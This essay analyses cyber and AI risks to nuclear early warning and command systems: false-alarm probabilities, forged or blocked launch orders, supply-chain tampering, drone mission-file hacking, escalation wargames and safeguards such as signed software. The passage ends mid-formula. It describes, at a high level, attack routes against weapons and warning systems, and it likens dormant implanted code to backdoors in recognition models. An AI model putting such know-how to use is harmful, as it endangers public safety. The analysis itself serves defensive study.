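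On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more, all with high confidence. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the alarm as false because five missiles made little sense as a first strike, he knew the system was new, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

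Nobody had hacked the satellites either. They recorded real light, and the software misread it, much as recognition software can misread a printed poster. The alarm came only weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, when the Soviet Union and the United States were deeply suspicious of each other. Petrov's judgement was good, but he could have been wrong, and another officer might have passed the warning on.

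### How much do two sensors prove?

The United States guards against false warnings through dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes as using two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight reflected off a cloud may resemble a rocket engine in satellite data, but the cloud won't resemble a missile on radar.

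Bayes' rule gives the probability that an attack is real once the alarms have sounded:

probability of attack = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the probability of an attack before accounting for the alarms, *d* is the chance of getting these alarms if there is an attack, and *f* is the chance of getting them if there isn't.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack during a tense hour is 1 in 10,000. Each sensor detects a real attack 99% of the time and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 such hours. If only one sensor has reported so far, and it reports an attack, the probability that the attack is real is about 9%, because false alarms are much more common than attacks.

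If two independent sensors both report an attack, *d* is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The chance that both are wrong is 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000, or one in a million, so the probability of a real attack rises to 99%.

Now suppose both sensors send their data through one computer, and an attacker or a fault can make that computer falsely show that both have detected an attack.

| Chance per hour that the shared computer shows a false attack | Probability that the attack is real when both sensors agree |
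|---|---|
| Zero (fully independent sensors) | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

In the bottom row, the second sensor adds almost no information. Officers would see two confirmations and might feel nearly certain, although the evidence would be no better than a single alarm.

The independence of the satellites and radars is therefore only part of the protection. The Congressional Research Service describes a system that combines data from both before passing an assessment to the president. Somebody has to combine the reports within minutes, but a single compromise anywhere the data come together could affect both. Unal and Lewis similarly warn that dual phenomenology is "not infallible".

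A third source that bypasses the shared computer would help a great deal. In the 1 in 10,000 row, if another independent sensor with the same reliability should be able to detect the missiles but doesn't, the probability of an attack falls from 49% to about 1%. Officers settled the 1979 alarm in roughly this way. But satellites can detect a missile's engine soon after launch, while a ground radar can't detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon, so a blank radar screen in the first few minutes is weak evidence that nothing is coming.

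The starting probability matters just as much. In calm times, if the chance of an attack in the next hour were 1 in 10 million, even two independent alarms would leave only a 9% chance that the attack was real. In a severe crisis, if the starting chance were 1 in 100, two alarms passing through a single computer that falsely reports an attack in 1 hour out of 10,000 would raise the chance of a real attack to 99%.

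That last figure assumes that the false alarm comes at random, as it would from a faulty chip. An attacker could wait for a crisis before planting one. If the chance of a planted warning in that hour were also 1 in 100, the probability of a real attack would be only about 50%. Officers would have to judge how likely it was that someone had compromised the system when they had the least time to find out.

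### AI in the warning system

Public evidence suggests that AI still has a limited role in American nuclear operations. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They mention AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as one area of progress.

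Warning systems already use some automation to detect and track missiles, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could do more. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force to filter out false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI might also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of earlier ones, or detect a failing sensor from its odd readings. Such an anomaly detector might have caught the faulty chip in 1980.

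The Pentagon also wants software that combines data from many sensors into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported in September that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, was inviting proposals for such a system, called the "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". This was a request for proposals aimed at missile defence, so it doesn't show that such software now supports nuclear decisions. But the Congressional Research Service notes that some missile warning radars serve both missile defence and NC3.

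Software like this could reduce false alarms and still make the remaining ones more dangerous. Suppose it cuts each sensor's false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but introduces a 1 in 100,000 chance of an error that makes both sensors show an attack. Operators would see about a tenth as many single false alarms and would probably come to trust the system more. False alarms on both sensors would become ten times as common, rising from 1 in a million to about 1 in 100,000.

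Engineers could avoid much of this by showing the original sensor data, before any software combines it, on a separate display. The AI would help operators decide where to look, and they could still check what each sensor had detected.

Training the software is another problem because no country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack. Developers have to train and test it on rocket tests, space launches and simulations. A model could do very well on all of these and still misjudge a real attack. It might also discard a real missile as a false track, particularly if an enemy had learned what the software ignores.

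Agahi adds that AI may lack the political and military context to judge whether a launch is a real threat. Petrov used such context when he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. A designer could write that assumption into software, but an enemy who learned of it might begin an attack with only five missiles.

### A blocked or forged order

To launch a weapon with a forged order, an attacker would have to get past the crew's codes and, for many weapons, a coded lock. As a further safeguard, American submarines must surface and validate a launch order that arrives at an unexpected time, according to Unal and Lewis.

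These protections are less independent than they look if the same organisation creates and distributes all the codes. Someone who compromised that process might get a false message past several checks at once. But the attacker would need access to some of the country's most closely guarded secrets, and a suspicious crew could still ask questions. A launch caused by a forged order is therefore very unlikely, though the public has no way to estimate the probability.

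Blocking an order takes less precision, because the attacker doesn't need any codes. But American orders can travel by land line, satellite, radio and aircraft. The E-6B Mercury, a modified Boeing 707, relays orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles. An attacker who cut one route would mostly cause delay. Cutting them all at once would be much harder, unless they depended on a shared piece of equipment.

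On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, about a ninth of the US land-based force, for about 45 minutes. A poorly seated circuit card had put one launch centre's computer out of sync with the others, and that computer's signals disrupted the network they all shared. The Air Force found no sign of a hack and said it could still have launched the missiles from the air.

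This incident is good evidence that one small fault can cut off a whole squadron. The crews lost the ability to monitor and control the missiles, but nobody else gained it, so the incident is weak evidence that a hacker could launch one. Unal and Lewis report that a later government review found possible weaknesses linked to the silos' internet connections. These might have made the missiles' guidance malfunction, which would also disrupt an attack rather than start one.

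Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give a proper order and never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this tension the "always/never" problem. An extra lock makes an unauthorised launch harder, but it is also one more thing that can fail or that an enemy can jam.

A state that fears losing contact with its forces may relax its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized launch. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a backup command system called Perimeter so it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. A retired Soviet colonel, whom Unal and Lewis cite, said that only a crew could carry out the launch order, although many outsiders believed the system was fully automatic.

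Russia's Perimeter system shows how a blocked message could produce a false warning. If a backup system treats lost contact with leaders as a sign that they are dead, someone who cuts the communications creates part of the evidence that an attack has happened. The human crew is then a very important safeguard, but outsiders don't know how much of the current system is automatic.

### Tampering before the weapon arrives

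Keeping a system off the internet does little to protect it from a part that was compromised before it was installed. Unal and Lewis warn that an attacker could alter a chip during design or manufacture, or reach a submarine's computers through maintenance equipment while it is in port. Hidden code might stay inactive until the system received a launch order, so ordinary tests would have trouble finding it, just as they miss backdoors in recognition models.

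North Korea may be especially exposed to sabotage through foreign parts. Investigators who examined debris from a rocket it launched in 2012 found parts from Britain, the United States and South Korea. A country that can't make all its own components has to trust its suppliers or inspect what they send. Foreign parts create an opportunity for sabotage, but their presence doesn't prove that anyone altered them.

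GAO's audit *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) examined the work of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains American warheads. Officials told GAO that the older designs contain little at-risk information technology. Newer warheads, which will start entering the stockpile after 2030, may contain more.

Present warheads are hard to hack largely because they contain so little that can be hacked. New warheads may have less of this protection, but their designers can plan for security from the start. In 2023 the team developing the W93, one of the new designs, was preparing to include security engineers.

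GAO was more worried about the factories. NNSA estimated that its sites could have hundreds of thousands of systems that control machinery or buildings, including about 46,000 at one site in Kansas City that help to design and make weapon components. By May 2023, only the Nevada site had broken down its most important capability into individual systems, assessed the risks to each and identified ways to reduce them. NNSA also found that it had no realistic model of how someone might attack its weapons through their computers, and was developing one.

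Suppliers were another weak point. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) found that three of the seven contractors running NNSA's sites didn't think they had to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity. NNSA has since made clear that they do, and GAO now lists all nine of its recommendations as implemented. This is progress, but GAO was checking whether NNSA had adopted better rules and plans, and didn't test whether an attacker could still get a bad part into a warhead.

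Someone who managed to tamper with a nuclear weapon could more easily make it fail than make it explode. A nuclear explosion requires many parts to work in the right order, and designers add safety devices that keep the warhead from arming until it has gone through conditions like those of a real flight. Disrupting any part of this sequence could produce a dud. Tampering with a missile's guidance might also send it to the wrong place, but only after a government had decided to launch it.

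### An uncrewed nuclear torpedo

Russia's Poseidon is a large, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had launched one from a submarine and started its reactor. Unal and Lewis call it by its Pentagon name, Kanyon, and describe it as a submarine that can fire ballistic missiles. Later descriptions present it as a single weapon that carries its warhead to the target.

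Poseidon is an autonomous weapon only if it can choose its own target, such as an aircraft carrier, instead of travelling to coordinates set before launch. Russia has released too little information to tell whether it can.

Hacking Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo on its way to a target would be very difficult. Seawater absorbs most radio signals, so satellite navigation doesn't work at depth, and an attacker would have no satellite signal to spoof. For the same reason, Russia would probably have trouble calling the torpedo back. An abort message would have to travel by very low-frequency radio or by sound, and each carries little data.

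A ballistic missile can't be recalled either, but its flight lasts about half an hour. A torpedo travelling 8,000 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour would take 80 hours. In that time Russia might discover that it had acted on a false warning, or the two sides might agree to stop fighting, but Russia couldn't call the torpedo back as it could a bomber with a working radio.

An attacker could more plausibly get in before launch, through the mission file, the software or the maintenance equipment. Tampering at that stage would cause a nuclear strike on the wrong place only if Russian staff missed the change, the Russian government ordered a launch, the submarine's crew released the torpedo, and the warhead armed despite whatever locks and position checks it has. Those locks and checks offer much less protection if they run on the computer that the attacker altered.

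Tampering could do harm even without an explosion. A Poseidon on a peacetime test would contain a reactor even if it carried no warhead, and a navigation failure caused by tampering could wreck it on a coast. An ordinary software fault could have the same result and is probably more likely.

### Why testers know so little

NC3 is much harder to test than a new radio or drone. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that it comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. If each had a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chances were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. But a flaw in one system might not let an attacker do anything important, because other systems may compensate for it. Testers need to attack the systems together to find out what a flaw would let an attacker do.

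DOT&E's report for 2023 explained why NC3 is hard to test. The system mixes old and new equipment, parts of it are always changing, and it lacks the spare capacity to operate and undergo testing at the same time. Testers can't shut down missile warning to run a test. DOT&E was therefore paying for a detailed virtual copy of some of the older systems, which red teams could attack without affecting the real ones.

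Using a virtual copy is sensible, but it may leave out important faults in the real system. Engineers copying the Wyoming launch network would probably have correctly installed the circuit card that was installed incorrectly in the real one. A copy is better for finding software flaws and practising recovery from them.

DOT&E has published almost nothing about what its nuclear assessments found. Its *FY19 Cybersecurity* says that it took part in classified assessments throughout fiscal year 2019 and briefed the results to the Pentagon's top leaders, who then paid much more attention to the subject. They may have reacted this way because the results were alarming or because nobody had examined the problem properly before.

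According to the same report, most of the Pentagon's red teams worked at or below the level of a moderately capable attacker, and none could routinely match an advanced state. If a moderately skilled team fails to break in, that is fairly good evidence that the system can withstand moderately skilled attackers, but weak evidence that it can withstand Russia or China, the attackers that matter most for American nuclear forces.

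Oversight has continued since then. American law requires a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would withstand a cyberattack. Congress has also ordered an independent "Failsafe Review" of the risks that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent nuclear use. In January 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General announced an audit of what the Pentagon had done to protect its high-risk NC3 systems (*Project Announcement*, 2026). In July, *Air Force Faces Oversight, Acquisition Challenges on Nuclear C2 & Comms System* (Martin, 2026) reported that GAO had found problems in how the Air Force oversees and buys NC3 equipment. Buying problems can keep old equipment in service longer than planned, though they don't prove that a system is insecure.

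Some modernisation may also remove accidental barriers to intruders. According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*, the Air Force keeps maintenance data on the Minuteman III in about 60 disconnected systems and wants a single AI interface for them. This would help technicians find faults, but it might also let an intruder learn a great deal from one place or mislead technicians about many missiles at once. The Air Force could reduce that danger by giving the interface read-only access to maintenance records and keeping it separate from the launch system.

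### What would settle it

The most useful test would give a very strong red team several months inside a realistic copy of the American system. The team would try to make satellites and radars show the same false attack, get a crew to accept a forged order, and block a genuine order on every channel. Officers on duty would know that a test might happen, but not when. The Pentagon could then publish how often the team succeeded at each task without revealing its methods.

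If the team could easily fake one sensor's report but never both, the result would support the commanders' confidence in dual phenomenology. If it could fake both by compromising a single computer, the risk of a false warning would deserve far more attention than the risk of a stolen launch code. The test should also record how long officers took to discover the deception, since 20 minutes might be too late.

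For warheads, NNSA could secretly place altered but harmless parts among those arriving from suppliers and count how many its inspectors caught. Even if the inspectors caught all 30 parts in a test, their true miss rate could still be about 10%, which is far too high for a nuclear weapon, so the agency would need to repeat the test for years.

Some secrecy is unavoidable. A government that described its weak points would help its enemies, and admitting that it might lose contact with its missiles could tempt an enemy to try to cut them off. But secrecy also means that outsiders can do little to check commanders' assurances or critics' warnings.

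Nearly all the public evidence concerns the United States. China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea publish little or nothing about how they test their nuclear systems, and Russia doesn't publish much more. In 2013 General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, told a senator he didn't know whether Russia and China could stop a cyberattack from launching one of their missiles.

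## Could a hacked conventional weapon start a nuclear crisis?

A hacked conventional weapon could start a nuclear crisis, but several people would have to misjudge the situation before the crisis led to nuclear war. The danger comes mostly from equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. If a hacked drone wrecks a radar used to detect nuclear missiles, the radar's owner may suspect that missiles are coming, even though nobody has hacked a nuclear system. So far, leaders have let stray weapons and lost drones pass without a nuclear crisis.

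### Why hitting a radar is different

Much of the later writing on this subject starts from the argument in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018). Acton, who works on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, examines entanglement, the mixing of conventional and nuclear systems. The United States, for instance, uses some of the same communications and early-warning equipment for both kinds of operation. An enemy in a conventional war has good reason to attack these dual-use systems, but doing so would also weaken American control of nuclear forces.

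*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) calls such strikes "incidental attacks" because the attacker is only trying to win the conventional war. Acton thinks they are becoming more likely because conventional weapons can threaten more of these systems than before, and American cost-cutting since the Cold War has left fewer backups.

New weapons can also give a nuclear system a conventional role. Ground radars have trouble detecting long-range gliding missiles, so if the United States deployed conventional ones, Russia would probably look for them with its early-warning satellites. The United States would then have a reason to attack those satellites in a conventional war.

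A country whose radar was damaged might take the strike as preparation for a nuclear attack, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". It might also fear losing its nuclear weapons and use some while it still could. Or it might worry about losing the sensors it needs to find and destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons, and attack those weapons before it lost the sensors.

How a country reacts probably depends on how safe it thinks its own nuclear weapons are. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) writes that China and Russia currently fear a disarming attack, while the United States doesn't. But he thinks even the United States could misread an attack on its warning system. In 2018, the United States said publicly that it might respond with nuclear weapons to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command systems.

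Chatham House's *Entanglement of Conventional and Nuclear Command and Control* objects that this reasoning assumes states are already inclined to escalate and leaves out people's ability to choose otherwise. The objection is a good answer to the claim that a strike on a radar would lead automatically to nuclear war, but a weaker one to Acton, who says only that the strike would put leaders under pressure to make a terrible choice.

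Acton mostly has in mind attacks that a government orders. A hacked weapon could do the same damage without an order, and the radar's owner might not be able to tell the difference at first. In *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, Johnson and Krabill (2020) describe a similar, fictional case in which false images make a weapon mistake an airliner for a military target, escalating a conflict. At the time, they described AI's effect on nuclear security as "largely theoretical".

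### A hypothetical strike on a radar

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, are fighting a limited war over a border region. A sends 40 autonomous drones to attack a fuel depot. Someone has tampered with the mission files, and 12 of the drones fly to one of B's early-warning radars and wreck its antenna. A says it never meant to attack the radar. B's leaders have a few hours to decide how to respond.

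| Stage | What happens | What could stop the crisis here |
|---|---|---|
| Before impact | The drones turn towards the radar | A aborts the attack, or B shoots the drones down |
| First minutes | B loses the radar's data | Other sensors cover the gap and show no missiles |
| First hours | A denies intent | B believes A, or waits for evidence |
| B's response | B considers raising its nuclear alert | B protests or responds only with conventional weapons |
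| A's response | A sees B's forces on alert | A treats the alert as a precaution and doesn't match it |
| Final decision | One side considers using nuclear weapons | Its leaders refuse |

A may not be able to stop the drones, because many autonomous drones have no receiver. B's air defences have a better chance, particularly if B guards the radar well.

After the impact, B has more time than it would have after a missile warning. Johnson and Krabill report that officers at NORAD have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of a missile attack. Here, B has lost a radar but hasn't detected any missiles, so it can wait and check its other sensors. If A had destroyed the radar to hide a nuclear attack, the missiles would probably follow soon, before B could adjust.

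Suppose B initially thinks there is a 5% chance that A is preparing a nuclear strike. If A really is, there is a 90% chance of another sign within an hour, such as an attack on a second radar. If it isn't, the chance is 5%. After an hour without another sign, the probability that A is preparing a nuclear strike is:

0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.95) = about 0.6%

If drones hit a second radar during that hour, the probability of a nuclear attack instead rises to about 49%. That figure assumes that if A were innocent, a second strike would be a coincidence with only a 5% chance of happening. If the same tampered file had gone to several drone units, that chance might be 50%, and the probability of a nuclear attack would be only about 9%. B wouldn't know about the file, so it could mistake a fault shared by A's drones for a coordinated plan.

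B can learn very little from A's denial, because A would probably deny intent whether or not it was guilty. Mission files and flight logs would be more convincing, but A might refuse to show an enemy how someone hacked its drones, and B might take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

B might also blame A for something a third party did. Acton points out that investigators usually get better at identifying an attacker with time, but they may not have enough of it in a crisis. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it found that someone had hacked its military networks. Officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

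If B remains suspicious, it might move its missile launchers out of their bases. This would make them harder to destroy, but A could see the move as preparation for an attack and put its own forces on alert. Each side would then have much better reason to fear the other than B had when its radar was damaged.

The crisis would have to get past all six stages to end in nuclear use. To take invented numbers, if it had an independent 30% chance of getting past each stage, it would end in nuclear use about once in 1,400 cases. At 70% per stage, the chance would be about 12%. The setting therefore matters a lot, because a severe war could weaken every safeguard at once. Frightened leaders are less likely to believe a denial, wait for evidence or ignore an alert.

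### An advantage that has to stay secret

Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay are sceptical about most claims made for cyberwar, but they make an exception for nuclear crises. Their paper *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) starts from the fact that a country can show off its nuclear missiles without making them much less dangerous, since an enemy can do little to stop them. A hack, by contrast, usually works only while the victim doesn't know about it. Stuxnet took years to develop, but defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

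A government that can secretly disable a rival's weapons has trouble using that ability to deter the rival. A vague threat sounds like a bluff, and a detailed one reveals what the rival needs to fix. If the government says nothing, the rival remains confident in its weapons and may take risks it would avoid if it knew they could be disabled.

A secret ability to disable an enemy's weapons can make it impossible to reach a deal. Suppose A and B are arguing over territory worth 100 points. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war and, win or lose, would lose 10 points from the fighting, so each would accept any deal worth at least 40. Now A secretly finds a way to disable many of B's weapons, and its chance of winning rises to 80%. A now wants at least 70 points, but B doesn't know this and still wants at least 40. There are only 100 points to divide, so no deal can satisfy both.

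The damage from a nuclear war should make a deal much easier to reach. If each side would lose 50 points in a war, A would accept a deal worth 30 points and B would accept almost any deal. The hack is most dangerous when A believes it would also stop B's nuclear missiles, because A may then ignore most of that damage when deciding whether to accept a deal.

For that reason, the argument applies better to hacks of nuclear command than to hacks of conventional weapons. A secret way to divert B's drones would improve A's chances on the battlefield but leave B's nuclear missiles working. That secret advantage could still help start a conventional war that neither side would have chosen with full information, and that war could later put dual-use radars at risk.

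Even in Gartzke and Lindsay's account, secrecy doesn't always lead to war. A country that discovers the hack might realise it is weaker than it thought and compromise, or it might panic and use its weapons before losing them. They also accept that some hacks are hard to remove quickly, so the attacker could briefly use them as a threat. They think the danger is greatest between a strong country and a much weaker one, such as the United States and North Korea. Overall, they consider the risk of nuclear war very small and expect these hacks to raise it slightly.

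### How many sensors, and how much trust

The effect of losing a radar also depends on the rest of the network. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) argues that earlier writing largely overlooked this. A network with many overlapping sensors can lose several and keep working, but if a single centre combines their data, that centre is a weak point, as it is for false warnings.

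If B lost such a centre, it might no longer be able to see whether missiles were coming. If the centre also supported B's conventional forces, A would have an ordinary military reason to attack it.

If B also uses its conventional sensors for nuclear warning, this entanglement gives it more ways to check for missiles, but it also gives an enemy more reasons to attack equipment that B needs for that warning. Schneider thinks the safest network would keep conventional and nuclear missions separate and have many small parts with several connections between them. It would also be the least efficient and the most expensive.

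She is most worried about attacks that corrupt data, because operators who find one false report may stop trusting the others. A drone strike is less confusing, since B can see that its radar is broken. But if B learned that someone had hacked A's drones, it might suspect that the same attacker had got into its own warning system, and start doubting the satellites that would otherwise reassure it.

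Schneider's argument is plausible, but she bases it mainly on network theory. It would be more convincing with evidence from real crises that countries with sparse networks reacted more aggressively than those with dense ones.

### What 580 players did

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a wargame to study how people might react to hacks of nuclear command. They divided 580 players into 115 teams, usually of four to six people. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country whose neighbour was equally strong and also had nuclear weapons.

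The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group learned that they could hack their neighbour's nuclear command, and teams in the second learned that their neighbour could hack theirs. The third group had both the ability and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither. The hack had a "high probability of success" and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

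Each team wrote a plan for a fairly mild crisis, then another for an invasion in which the neighbour was considering using nuclear weapons first. No team used nuclear weapons in the mild crisis.

| Group | Raised nuclear alert in the mild crisis | Used the hack in the severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could hack the neighbour | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Could hack and be hacked | 38% | 92% | 11% |
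| Could be hacked | 28% | Not given the hack | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not given the hack | 0% |

If the groups were about the same size, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons, all of them in the two groups that could hack their neighbour. If the hack had made no difference, the chance of all nine being in those two groups would have been about 1 in 500. The gap between 21% and 11% is much weaker evidence, because it probably reflects only about six teams versus three.

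The teams seemed very confident in hacking. In the severe crisis, just over 30% of the teams without the hack still included one in their plans. Many teams combined the hack with air strikes or other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Gartzke and Lindsay had warned that a secret advantage could encourage such attacks before the advantage disappeared.

No team cited fear of being hacked in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons, and many players said this fear made them more cautious. But some teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating launches or letting lower-level commanders order them. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its nuclear command.

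This delegation is the wargame's most worrying finding for a case like the drone strike. If B had already given its commanders such orders, a stray drone that hit a command centre could trigger a nuclear launch before B's leaders had considered A's denial, removing several of the chances to stop the crisis.

The wargame didn't test stray or hacked conventional weapons. Schneider and colleagues deliberately gave teams an unusually powerful hack, which they thought unlikely to exist unless a country had a very centralised command system with few backups. Nobody played the neighbour, so teams never had to deal with its response. Only 16% of players said they had nuclear expertise, and the exercise took about three hours. The study is useful for comparing the groups, but it can't show how often a real government would use nuclear weapons.

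Other games are a reason to be cautious about any single result. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compared a survey with a wargame and found that a tendency towards escalation in the survey was weaker in the game. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games held in 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. How much AI the rival used had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

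### Cases that leaders let pass

Sceptics can point to incidents in which governments stayed calm. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea, and the US military had to bring it down in the water. The United States protested but didn't retaliate militarily. NATO countries have also let dozens of drone incursions pass without attacking the countries that launched the drones.

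In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early reports blamed Russia, but within a day Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile. If NATO had responded to the first reports with force, it could have attacked a nuclear power over a missile Russia hadn't fired.

The attack most like the hypothetical one took place in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir. Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons, which is good evidence that damage to such a radar doesn't automatically lead to nuclear use. But Ukraine has no nuclear missiles, so Russia had less reason to think the strike was meant to hide a nuclear attack than if American drones had hit the radar.

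India's accidental missile launch is a better test because both countries had nuclear weapons. On 9 March 2022 India fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, which came down near the Pakistani city of Mian Channu. According to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*, it was the first time one nuclear-armed state's cruise missile had landed in another. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, reported that it was unarmed. It damaged a wall about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan and hurt nobody.

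India took two days to admit the launch publicly. DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) quoted the defence ministry blaming a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. That August, an inquiry held three officers mainly responsible for not following procedure, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* reported that the air force later told a court the missile's combat connectors had been left attached to a junction box. When the missile landed, Pakistan couldn't have known that nobody had hacked it.

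Pakistan prepared a similar missile to fire back but held off because something about the Indian launch seemed wrong, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022). India didn't use the direct hotline between the two armies' top commanders, according to NDTV's *Indian Missile Accident Nearly Led to Pak Retaliation*, which summarised the Bloomberg report.

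The Indian government later said the accident could have led to war, as The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reported. The government was then defending its dismissal of one of the officers, so it had a reason to stress how serious the mistake was. The claim that Pakistan prepared a missile also rests on anonymous sources. It is therefore hard to know how close the two countries came to fighting.

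Still, the case supports the sceptics fairly well. Pakistan held back even though India gave no public explanation for two days, much longer than B has in the hypothetical. But the missile carried no warhead, killed nobody and arrived while the two countries were at peace. South Asian Voices' *The Luck Factor* warns that failing to use the hotline could have more serious consequences in a future conflict.

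In May 2025, India attacked Pakistan after a terrorist attack, and the two countries fought for four days. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* notes that India deliberately fired cruise missiles, including the BrahMos, at Pakistan for the first time. Neither country used nuclear weapons, which is further evidence that leaders can fight a limited war without using them. But if India had accidentally launched another BrahMos during those four days, Pakistan would have had little reason to think it was different from the others.

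### Better evidence

Pakistan could clear up a lot about the 2022 missile incident by publishing what its officers saw, when they decided the launch was probably an accident, and whether they really prepared to fire back. If they recognised the mistake because the missile flew alone and carried no warhead, the case would offer little reassurance about a swarm of armed drones. It would be more reassuring if they had decided to wait for an explanation regardless of the damage.

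Nuclear-armed states could also compile a confidential record of incidents involving stray weapons and lost drones, including incidents they never made public. For each one, they would need to record whether either side raised its nuclear alert level. The public cases can't show how often such incidents lead to a higher alert level, because governments may hide the most frightening ones.

A new wargame could test how teams respond to the drone strike. Teams playing the two countries would respond to each other's moves, and the researchers would vary whether the radar had a nuclear role, whether the drones' owner shared the drones' logs, and whether the countries were already at war. If 25% of teams raised their nuclear alert level without the logs, and sharing the logs cut that to 10%, the researchers would need about 100 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.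 Each group would need nearly as many teams as Schneider and colleagues had in their whole study.

Forecasts could help show how uncertain people are. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that asked skilled forecasters and subject experts how likely nuclear use and further escalation were, then compared their answers. A similar study could ask them about each stage of the drone crisis separately. If they mostly agreed that B would wait for evidence but disagreed about what A would do after an alert, researchers would know to study A's decision first.

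## Which safeguards and rules would reduce the risk?

Digital signatures and hard limits on how long and where a weapon can operate would prevent or contain many of these failures at fairly low cost. They would help much less when a drone misreads a target. National and international rules mostly concern human control, which helps only if the people in control have accurate information.

### Signing software and mission files

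A digital signature lets a drone check that a file came from its owner and that nobody has changed it since. The owner's computer reduces the file to a short fingerprint called a hash, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single coordinate in the file produces a completely different hash. The owner signs the hash with a private key kept at headquarters, and the drone checks the signature with a matching public key.

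Public-key signatures suit weapons that may crash on enemy territory, because a captured drone contains only the public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. If every drone held the same secret password instead, an enemy who recovered it from one wreck could compromise the whole fleet.

Signatures don't help if an attacker steals the private key or alters a file before the owner signs it. To reduce this risk, the owner can have two people check and sign each mission file on separate computers. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising each computer, the chance of getting a false file through falls from 5% to 0.25%, but the second signature adds very little if both computers have the same flaw.

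Old software also has valid signatures, so an attacker might reinstall a version with a known flaw. The drone can prevent this by keeping a counter that only goes up and rejecting any version with a number below it.

Checking a signature adds almost no work to each flight. Most of the work is in guarding the signing keys, replacing stolen ones and getting urgent changes signed for units at the front.

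### Limiting the damage

Designers can also keep a drone's target list and recognition model on a separate computer that the data link can't write to. An intruder on the link might still send the drone to the wrong place, but couldn't add buses to its list of targets. The drawbacks are that operators can't assign a new kind of target in flight and the extra computer adds weight.

Varying the software across a fleet limits how many drones one flaw can affect. Suppose an army divides 500 drones equally among five versions, and the enemy has an independent 1% chance of finding a usable flaw in each version. The average number of compromised drones is five, the same as if every drone ran one version. The chance of losing at least one version rises from 1% to about 5%, but the chance of losing all 500 falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion.

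Real versions would not be that independent. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs written separately to do the same job. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independent errors would explain. Five recognition models trained on the same pictures could likewise all misread the same bus.

Hard limits on time work whatever caused the error. A drone that can fly in any direction at speed *v* for time *t* can reach any point within this area:

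reachable area = π(*vt*)²

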